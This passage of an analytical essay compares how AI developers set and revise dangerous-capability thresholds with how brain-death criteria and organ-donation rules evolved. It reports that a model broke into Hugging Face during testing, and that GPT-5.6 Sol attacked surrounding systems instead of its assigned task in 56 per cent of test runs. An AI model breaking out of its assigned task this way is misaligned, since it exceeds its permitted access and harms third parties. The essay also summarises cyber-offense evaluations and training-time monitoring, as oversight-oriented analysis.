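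The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question. The company's announcement gives no group sizes or success rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the model helped only a little or the trial was too small to detect a larger benefit. Such trials also finish after stronger models have arrived, which is partly why Anthropic remains in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity".

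A slow trial can more easily confirm that a threshold has been crossed than clear a new model. If it finds that last year's model helped novices a great deal, this year's stronger model probably does too, and the company can act on the finding. But a finding of little or no help shows only that last year's model was safe in this respect, and the company still doesn't know whether the model it wants to release is.

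Sixteen months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI was in much the same position with Astra. It had run laboratory uplift studies on earlier models, and it wrote that further studies might change its conclusion that Astra should count as High.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

Hacking is easier to test than weapon-making, because testers can let a model attempt the dangerous task. They can run a real web browser on an isolated computer and see whether the model breaks into it. If it does, they have a working attack and don't have to infer the ability from a score.

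On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Anthropic had taken the same kind of precaution with Opus 4. But on 1 September, OpenAI went further and declared that Astra did meet the threshold.

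OpenAI began with standard benchmarks. In one, a model gets 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn each into a working attack. Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI treated this score with caution because the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

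Other tests also showed a large gap between the two models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a program does without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking through software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware (run by Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attacks with many stages, average success (run by Irregular) | 27% | 59% |

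The best evidence came from attacks on widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some ordinary tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They could supervise it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser's protective "sandbox", but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took it another 12 hours. Astra also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

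The outside security company Irregular found more limits. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges on real systems, 30 per cent of the Medium ones and 39 per cent of the Hard ones, but none of the Elite ones. Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

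One of OpenAI's two conditions for the Critical level requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's experts had shown such success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular added successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but not on fully hardened versions. Whether these results amount to "many" is debatable, and a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that they don't.

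One successful attack proves that a model has an ability, so OpenAI's successes should still count for more than Irregular's failures, which may only mean that the model needed more time or better tools. Irregular also ran its tests without internet access, which OpenAI's experts allowed.

### The written judgement and the sign-off

OpenAI reached three different kinds of conclusion about one model, Astra. It found that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, treated it as High in biology without being sure that it was, and found that it was not High in automated AI research. Astra had still solved 78 per cent of a set of real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix.

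Staff then wrote an internal report on the safeguards. OpenAI published only a summary, because some details could help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group used the full report to make its recommendation, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient for release. Withholding the details is reasonable, but it means outsiders can examine the evidence that Astra is dangerous more closely than the evidence that its safeguards work.

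Anthropic now publishes its written judgements as Risk Reports every three to six months, with some passages removed. Each report must relate what the models can do to who might misuse them and which protections are in place. This is more useful than a list of scores, because the same score can be alarming or harmless depending on the threats and protections.

### An outside check on Astra

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, published its own results in December 2026. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from security specialists. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weak route for models to find, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this one had stronger security and no planted route.

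GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Successful runs had a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In April, the AI Security Institute reported that the first model to complete an easier network with a planted route had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

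The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. OpenAI had summarised its own finding in terms close to one condition for that level, which concerns "many" systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute's results bear on the other condition, a new kind of attack planned and carried out from only a general goal. The results therefore strengthen the rating without depending on what "many" means.

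In the test, the institute turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended, as if an attacker had already gained some access to the network. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute described the results as a lower bound.

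Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence about this network, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record. The results are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs were on the same one. The institute spent five months building the test, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. The institute now can't use the success rate on Zero Energy to tell whether the next model is better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

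The results of the outside testing came three months after OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra, too late to affect that decision. Results published after a release can only help people judge whether the developer was right, unlike a second doctor's examination of a patient, which can stop a declaration of death.

### No record of outcomes

Doctors could check their tests for brain death against what happened to patients, as they did in the 1977 study and in autopsies. This evidence had gaps, but it could have proved the criteria wrong.

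AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophic misuse, because they can't give a dangerous model to would-be terrorists and count the attacks. If a company adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to need them. Doctors face a similar problem when they turn off the ventilator after declaring death, but they can still examine the brain afterwards.

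Waiting for more experience will not help developers much. If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. Even with no catastrophe, the three years since the first frontier safety framework would therefore be compatible with a rate as high as one a year. Showing that the rate was below one a century would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

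There is more to learn from cybersecurity, because smaller attacks happen all the time. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access. These attacks resemble the danger behind OpenAI's High level, where AI lets attackers do more of what they already know how to do, but they don't test whether the Critical level is in the right place.

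OpenAI designed a new test in response to one real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. The test used the hardest tasks from the exercise that had led to the break-in and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. These results are useful evidence about how the models behave, but they have little bearing on how much harm someone could deliberately do with them. Near misses like this are probably the closest thing to patient outcomes that developers will get, which is a good reason to report them in detail.

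### Acting before the line is crossed

Without a record of outcomes, a company that waits for proof may wait until someone has used the model to do serious harm. Safeguards that cost C and would prevent a loss of L are worth having, even before there is proof, whenever the chance of that loss is greater than C/L. When L is thousands of deaths, even a small chance justifies a considerable expense. Jonas reasoned in much the same way when he argued that doctors should lean towards life.

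Anthropic found that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place by itself at a reasonable cost to the company. Astra's safeguards had greater drawbacks. They delayed the model, and OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to security. Some of that work is defensive. If a hospital's security team can't use the model to find a flaw, an attacker with a different model may exploit it, so the safeguards can also increase the risk they are meant to reduce.

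Precaution becomes harder to sustain when a threshold triggers something more drastic than filters. Anthropic thinks one company alone might be unable to provide some of the protections it had in mind for more capable models, which is one reason it rewrote its policy. If a company had to halt development whenever it couldn't rule out an ability, it would probably halt often, because quick tests now rule out little. It would then have a strong reason to demand more proof before halting or to change the rule.

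Precautionary safeguards work best when they are not too burdensome and the company keeps trying to find out whether it needs them. OpenAI did this with Astra's hacking ability and had an answer in less than four weeks. In biology, Anthropic began taking precautions in May 2025 because it was unsure whether they were needed, and in February 2026 it still could not say whether its models had definitely passed the threshold.

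## How AI thresholds have been rewritten

Anthropic rewrote the policy containing its biology threshold in the same month that it admitted it could not say whether its models had passed that threshold. In August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework that defines Critical. Both companies had learned things worth acting on. But each was changing a rule that restrains its own behaviour, so outsiders need a way to tell whether a change improves the rule or lets the company avoid it.

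### Four ways a threshold can move

A threshold can move even if nobody edits it. The history of brain death has examples of four ways this can happen:

1. The words change, as when the Kansas legislature added a definition of death based on the brain in 1970.
2. People read the same words differently, as when Nevada's highest court took "accepted medical standards" to mean standards accepted across the country.
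3. The tests change, as when the 2023 guideline required carbon dioxide to reach 60 mm Hg and also rise by 20, where either had been enough before.
4. The consequence changes, as when surgeons began to keep the ventilator running after a declaration of death so that they could remove organs, although the Harvard committee had told doctors to turn it off.

Changes of wording are the easiest to notice, because anyone can compare two documents. Other changes can matter just as much. For example, a company could keep its description of a dangerous model but replace the duty to stop with a duty to write a report.

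### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and it had another by July. The first version detailed the safeguards for Anthropic's models at the time (ASL-2) and for the next level (ASL-3). Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it expected to know more about such models later.

Leaving the standard unwritten was reasonable in 2023, when language models were mostly chat programs. But a company that promises to meet a standard it has not yet written can later write one that it already meets. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, and rejected the idea because it would have undermined the intent of the policy.

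Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, extended the time allowed between rounds of testing from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Anthropic had finished one round three days after the old deadline. It had also replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing whether a model could work on its own, without updating the policy. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic disclosed all of this itself and judged that the risk had been minimal. It deserves credit for the disclosure, since outsiders would probably never have found out.

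In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help a moderately well-funded state develop weapons. It also split the threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up progress. In May, version 2.2 narrowed a security requirement.

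The lower research threshold lasted less than eleven months. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

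Two weeks later, as a model was getting close to the threshold, version 3.0 removed it. GovAI explains that the new policy has a single research threshold, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which is how Anthropic had previously defined the higher of its two thresholds. A model that replaces every entry-level researcher no longer triggers a duty unless it also speeds up progress that much. Some of the analysis continued, because Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

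Version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as cyberattack, which earlier versions had listed only as an ability under assessment. GovAI says Anthropic did not explain the removals in the policy, and suggests the company may have come to think these dangers were unlikely to lead to catastrophe. About six months later, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

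Some of the later changes came from people outside the company. Readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling the progress of AI itself or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic chose the first reading, which a model would reach later, and wrote that the choice did not significantly change the policy. The two readings can differ widely, however. In Anthropic's later example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so doubled progress means an 81-fold gain. If AI only doubles researchers' productivity, efficiency improves twice as fast but computing power still triples, and the year's gain is 3 × 9 = 27-fold.

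Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust can now ask for an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger more closely.

### The promise to pause

The most disputed change in version 3.0 was the removal of the commitment to pause. Anthropic had previously described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. The new policy omits this language.

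Anthropic argued that the old plan depended on governments and competitors also acting. Its ambiguous test results made a weak case for such action, and governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Some of the planned safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND, a US research organisation, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". If Anthropic had kept its promise, it might have had to stop for years while its competitors carried on.

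The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold, because the finding could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Without the pause, the company has less to lose by being honest about what a model can do. But GovAI points out that honesty also achieves less. A pause would have shown everyone that Anthropic took the danger seriously, but a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would not have the same effect.

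GovAI's reaction was negative at first and became more positive. It saw three options for Anthropic:

- keep the promise and fall behind;
- keep the promise and use an exception in the policy to avoid it;
- drop the promise openly and explain why.

GovAI preferred the last, partly because it had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. It also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place and now promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if they cost about the same.

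GovAI still thought Anthropic could have promised more, regardless of what competitors did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Instead, Anthropic publishes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic sets these goals and judges its own progress.

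Critics accuse Anthropic of turning an unconditional promise into a conditional one. GovAI agrees that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, but points out that the policy always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 made the exception much wider, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

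The critics are therefore right about what happened, but much of it happened in an October 2024 footnote, sixteen months before they complained. Version 3.0 then reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards for future models and will strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. This is a real loss, even though the old promise had a wide exception, because Anthropic would have had to defend any use of that exception.

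### OpenAI's first framework and its replacement

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI rules. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk and limited what the company could do with them at each level. In a February 2025 update for an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a revision with refined thresholds would follow later that year.

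OpenAI revised its framework in April. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk, and would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the two versions measured different things. Under the old framework, OpenAI repeated its tests after adding safeguards, so a dangerous model that had learned to refuse dangerous questions could get a medium rating. Under the new one, it tests what the model can do without safeguards, then decides separately whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI called the old method flawed, which seems right, because a user may find a way around refusals that stopped the testers.

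OpenAI's explanation for removing "low" and "medium" is less convincing. It wrote in the change log that these levels "were not operationally involved" in its work, but medium had been the highest rating at which it would release a model. OpenAI may have meant that a medium rating did not require staff to do anything, which is true of any level below the limit.

OpenAI stopped setting thresholds for persuasion because the harms did not fit its new definition of severe harm. It now handles them through rules for users, including restrictions on using its models in political campaigns and lobbying. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without access to classified information. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents these changes as "sharper capability categories".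 The categories are sharper, but OpenAI no longer has a threshold that a dangerously persuasive model would reach.

The framework also gained its clause about relaxing safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. The change log lists this as a clarification.

### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not updated it when Astra reached that level. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

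The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in that approach. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed this on underestimating what the model could do. Most of OpenAI's rules for models rated High concerned release or large-scale use by staff, but the break-in happened during testing.

OpenAI changed its practice before it changed the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a new monitoring system for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which those models use tools. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it immediately alerts staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring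 uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

In effect, this is a new capability threshold with its own consequence. It is stricter than anything the framework required for a model like Sol, but anyone who read only the framework would not know it existed.

OpenAI's duty to halt work on a Critical model became weaker in practice. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until the safeguards were in place, as the framework required. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that the framework required only extra safeguards when OpenAI forecast that a model would become Critical. Still, people who read the word "halt" in 2025 probably expected more than a slowdown.

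In August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company found Astra to be Critical under the old wording on 1 September and released it two days later. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards from training to release. No replacement for the April 2025 thresholds seems to have appeared by early December.

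The delay's one advantage was that nobody could accuse OpenAI of redefining Critical to get Astra released, because it judged Astra under the wording it had published sixteen months earlier.

### When revision is learning and when it is drift

The changes look different once they are sorted by what moved.

| What moved | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Two research thresholds became one (2026) | Persuasion lost its threshold (2025) |
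| Reading | "Doubling progress" took the meaning that is harder to reach (2026) | "Halt" became a slowdown (2026) |
| Tests | Up to six months between rounds instead of three (2024) | No more repeating ability tests with safeguards on (2025) |
| Consequence | No commitment to pause (2026) | Monitoring required for models like Sol (2026) |

Anthropic openly decided to change its policy in version 3.0 and published its reasons, so that change was not definitional drift. The wider exception in version 2.0 is closer to drift, as is OpenAI's looser reading of "halt", which it never announced.

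Drift is hard to see because each step can be small and sensible. Suppose a company revises its policy seven times, and each time lets models become 10 per cent more capable before the same duties apply. The threshold ends up almost twice as high (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). This example does not describe Anthropic's revisions, which did not all loosen the policy, but it is a reason to compare each new version with the first one as well as the previous one.

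A revision is more likely to reflect learning if the company can name something it did not know when it wrote the old rule, and if that discovery would justify the change even with no model near the threshold. OpenAI's revision on monitoring easily meets both conditions, because an unmonitored model had broken into another company. Its decision to stop testing models with their safeguards on also meets them, because the flaw in that method does not depend on how capable the latest model is.

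Anthropic's case is mixed. It did discover that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, but that uncertainty does not explain why it had to drop the threshold. In 2025, when Anthropic faced the same uncertainty about biological weapons, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It could have done the same for research by writing the affirmative case whenever it could not rule out that a model had reached AI R&D-4.

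Anthropic's argument about competitors is also only partly new. In 2023 it already knew that it had competitors and probably couldn't meet the highest standards alone. It later learned that governments would not step in as soon as it had hoped. That is a good reason to change a promise that depended on their help, but a weaker reason to drop a duty it could have carried out alone, such as writing the affirmative case.

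### Checks a reader can apply

Someone outside a company cannot see why it changed a threshold, but four questions can be answered from public documents.

A change to a threshold deserves more trust if the company announced it before a model came near the threshold, because the company did not yet know which of its products the new rule would affect. OpenAI gave notice of its 2025 revision in February and published it in April, and its models approached the High threshold in biology in June. A later change does not prove bad faith, because people often discover a rule's faults only when they have to use it. Nevada changed its law on brain death after the Hailu case, and the change was mostly an improvement.

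Anthropic keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online and provides marked-up comparisons for four of the later revisions, but it lists none for version 3.0, which changed the most. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a table of old and new duties would be easier to read than a marked-up comparison.

The best way to see how far a threshold has moved is to score past models under the new rule. For brain death, some patients who met the 2010 requirement for the apnea test would not meet the 2023 one, so the new line is clearly stricter. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for some of its tests. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the new browser test built for Astra. In September, OpenAI (2026) added Astra's results on updated alignment tests, but those tests do not decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

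Outside agreement to a change in thresholds is worth most when it comes before the change takes effect and from someone with the power to refuse it. GovAI gave version 3.0 cautious support only after it took effect, and could not have stopped it.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Two months before models approached High in biology | Two weeks after Anthropic found its research threshold hard to rule out | Eleven days after Astra might have been Critical |
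| Old and new texts | Log of twelve changes | Old version online, no marked-up comparison listed | New text still to come |
| Past models | General statement that none was dangerous enough | Risk Report on models already released | Nothing to score them against yet |
| Outside agreement | Not required | Partial, afterwards | OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations |

None of the three revisions does well on every check. OpenAI's 2025 revision does best on timing, but its detailed change log has no entry stating that the company had dropped its limit on releasing models above medium risk. To learn this, a reader would have had to compare the revision with the 2023 version.

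### Months and decades

The UDDA's wording has not changed in more than forty years, and the attempt to revise it stalled. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy in 32 months, or a new one about every four and a half months.

A threshold can move even when nobody can change its text. Legislators never altered the phrase "all functions of the entire brain", so doctors instead changed the tests and their reading of the law, through guidelines that no legislature voted on. Courts could go on citing the familiar wording, but it described what doctors were doing less accurately than before, and families had no easy way to find that out.

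Frequent revision, by contrast, makes a threshold unreliable. A threshold for future models is a company's promise about what it will do when keeping that promise has become expensive. If the company can rewrite the threshold shortly before then, governments and competitors cannot plan around it, and the company's own safety staff cannot rely on it when arguing about a launch date. Anyone checking whether the company kept its promise also has to work out which version was in force at the time.

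Even so, AI companies could not sensibly have kept their first frameworks for forty years. OpenAI, for example, would still be rating models by how they behaved with their safeguards on. Companies have good reason to replace their tests every few months, because tests go out of date with almost every new model. They have much less reason to change their commitments on biological weapons that often, because such a weapon would kill as many people now as in 2023.

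## Who gains from where a threshold is set

When a company loosens its own commitments on biological weapons, outsiders ask whether the change helped the company. Critics have asked a similar question about brain death since 1968, because the new criteria made some patients possible organ donors. Someone with a lot to gain can still set a threshold in the right place, so a motive alone does not show that the threshold is wrong. It is harder to show that the threshold would be different if nobody had gained from it than to find a motive.

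### The need for organs in 1968

The Harvard Medical School committee was open about its interest in organs. Its second reason for new criteria was that obsolete ones could "lead to controversy in obtaining organs for transplantation". The historian David Rothman recounts in *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991) that a blunter early draft cited a great need for the organs of hopelessly comatose patients, which could restore people who were still salvageable. Robert Ebert, the dean, objected that this suggested the committee wanted to redefine death to get more organs. He proposed the milder wording about controversy, which the committee used in its report.

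Ebert may have been hiding a motive or correcting a sentence that gave the wrong impression. Either way, the draft is better evidence than the printed version, because it was written before anyone had worried about how it would sound. It shows that the committee had the need for organs in mind as a reason to act, but not that this need changed any of the criteria.

Joseph Murray, the transplant surgeon on the committee, wrote Beecher a letter that both sides can quote. He called the dying patient and the need for organs "distinct and unrelated" problems, and said doctors had to decide when to declare death whether or not a transplant followed. In the next paragraph he asked whether society could accept losing organs "that are now being buried", and described patients "stacked up in every hospital in Boston" waiting for kidneys. He was probably sincere in both paragraphs, since a surgeon can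 believe that the definition of death is a separate question from transplantation and still hope for an answer that makes more organs available.

De Georgia concludes that transplantation was not a main reason for the committee's definition of brain death. Besides Schwab's work in the 1950s, he cites a lecture Beecher gave three days after the first human heart transplant, on the right of hopelessly unconscious patients to be let alone. Beecher considered transplantation experimental and urged caution. Clinton also thinks the committee's main stated concerns were the burden of treatment and its cost. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers*, an article on the definition of death in Muslim communities, is more critical, calling brain death a prerequisite for the advance of transplantation. Even if that is true, what the definition made possible is weak evidence of why the committee adopted it.

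The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *A change of heart and a change of mind*, Giacomini's study of the committee's files. The study found that transplant interests, "perhaps more kidney than heart", were particularly influential in tailoring the final criteria. This is compatible with most of what De Georgia says, because he mainly explains where the idea of brain death came from, while Giacomini explains how a committee turned it into criteria. The role of kidney transplants also weakens the argument based on Beecher's first letter predating the heart transplant, as Murray had been transplanting kidneys since 1954.

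The criteria are mixed evidence of whether the committee was mainly after organs. A committee that cared only about organs would be unlikely to have made doctors wait 24 hours and repeat every test, because a donor's organs can deteriorate in that time. It would also have been tempted to include patients in a persistent vegetative state. But Guy Alexandre, a former fellow of Murray's, had required falling blood pressure, and the committee left that requirement out. Its criteria therefore included patients with stable circulation, who make better donors.

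The need for organs probably influenced the choice of the word "death" more than the choice of tests. Murray was the member who crossed out "irreversible coma" and wrote in "death". Doctors could in principle have stopped the ventilator for a patient in irreversible coma, as Jonas argued, but under the dead donor rule no surgeon could take that patient's heart. Fear of a homicide charge was another reason to prefer "death", so the two motives cannot be fully separated. The connection was much more direct in Kansas two years later, where a transplant programme asked for the statute.

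In *As Good as Dead* (Greenberg, 2001), the bioethicist Stuart Youngner calls the committee's work "conceptual gerrymandering", comparing it to politicians redrawing electoral districts to win. Youngner does not oppose taking organs from these patients, but he thinks the committee should have asked the public whether surgeons could sometimes take organs from people who were only "as good as dead". His complaint is fair, because the committee made a choice that had large benefits for one group of patients and presented it as a medical finding about another. When philosophers and theologians called the definition "callous" and "dangerous", Beecher replied, according to The Harvard Crimson, that doctors had accepted it as an ethical definition. That was a poor answer to people who suspected that doctors had a stake in it.

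### Panels that widen the definition of a disease

The 1968 case can't show by itself how much an interest affects where a threshold is set, because we don't know what the committee would have decided without Murray. But medicine has many other panels that set thresholds. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan et al., 2013) examined panels that had recently reconsidered the definitions of common conditions in the United States. A wider definition means more patients, and so more sales for the companies that sell treatments.

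The study covered 16 publications on 14 conditions. Ten proposed a wider definition, one proposed a narrower one, and the effect of the other five was unclear. Some panels lowered the threshold for a diagnosis, and others created a category of "pre-disease" for people who did not yet qualify. In the 14 panels that disclosed their members' interests, an average of 75 per cent of members had ties to industry, as did 12 of the chairs. Members with ties typically had them to seven companies. None of the publications rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition might do, such as treating people who would never have become ill.

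If panels were equally likely to widen or narrow a definition, the chance of at least ten widenings in eleven clear changes would be about 0.6 per cent. The direction is therefore unlikely to be an accident, but the study can't show that industry money caused it. Almost all the panels had a chair with industry ties, so there was no good comparison group. Specialists also see the patients whom an old definition missed, and may favour a wider one without being paid. Companies may also seek out experts who believed in early treatment before receiving any money.

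A pattern like this is still a reason to examine a panel's work more closely. When most members have an interest in one result and the panel has not counted that result's harms, readers cannot tell whether its judgement is sound or biased. To measure the effect of the ties, researchers would need panels with and without them to consider the same evidence on the same disease.

### Separating the declaration from the transplant

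The Harvard committee suggested that the doctors who declare a patient dead and turn off the ventilator should take no part in any later transplant, to avoid "any appearance of self-interest". A surgeon with a recipient waiting would therefore have no say in whether the patient meets the criteria.

Excluding transplant surgeons from diagnosing death in individual cases is a good rule, because someone who needs the patient to be dead can more easily dismiss a doubtful flicker of a pupil. The rule was apparently not inevitable, since Giacomini reports an unsuccessful attempt to avoid it.

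However, the rule covers only who applies the criteria. Murray could not have declared his own donor dead, but he helped write the criteria that every other doctor would use. The doctors who can still declare death also have interests. The committee's first reason for new criteria included the need for hospital beds, and the doctor in charge of an intensive care unit may feel that need more than a transplant surgeon does. The colleagues this doctor consults are already "directly involved in the case", so they may have formed an opinion before the doctor asks for it.

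### Restarting the blood flow in a dead donor

A dispute over donors whose hearts have stopped shows the weakness of the separation rule most clearly. In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), the family of a patient with no hope of meaningful recovery agrees to end treatment. The heart stops, and doctors declare death. Minutes later, surgeons connect a pump that sends warm blood through the heart, lungs, liver and kidneys to keep them from deteriorating. They also clamp the vessels that lead to the head to keep the blood from reaching the brain.

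The clamps do not always keep blood from the brain. In November 2025 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, sent its members a safety notice, *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025). The notice confirmed "extremely rare" cases of blood returning to the brain and listed clamp failure and unusual anatomy among the possible causes. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon on one of the network's committees, was the first to report such cases to the government. According to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), she said surgeons had seen "signs of life".

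In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency in charge of the network, told the network to set up a working group, according to HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*. On 6 November 2026 the network's board approved the first national rules for the procedure, which take effect on 6 December. The rules require surgeons to clamp the vessels and also cut openings in them above the clamps, so that any blood that gets past a clamp drains away before it reaches the brain. They also recommend against giving donors paralysing drugs, which would hide any movement.

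Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, considers NRP ethical and, if surgeons do it properly, safe. He argues partly from need, since more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, about twelve of them die each day, and NRP could provide more organs in better condition. He describes the openings as a second safeguard in case the clamps fail.

Some critics object to the rules and others to the procedure itself. Morgan thinks the rules add little protection because most surgeons already did what they require, and she objects that the board adopted them as an emergency measure before the public could comment. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, objects to the procedure because death by the circulatory criterion assumes that nobody will try to restore circulation, and surgeons then restore it. In her view, they are "taking organs from people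 who are no longer dead". Smith (2026) goes further in *New Organ Transplant Rule Allows Organ Procurement Surgeons to Cause Brain Death* and argues that carrying out an unethical act more effectively does not make it right.

A defender could answer Ross that the brain gets no blood, so the person does not come back. This is a reasonable view of what matters in death, but it changes the criterion halfway through the procedure. The doctors declare death because circulation has stopped, and the surgeons then rely on the loss of the brain, without the examination that brain death requires. Better technique might resolve Morgan's objection, which is about whether surgeons can keep blood out of the brain, but it would not resolve Ross's.

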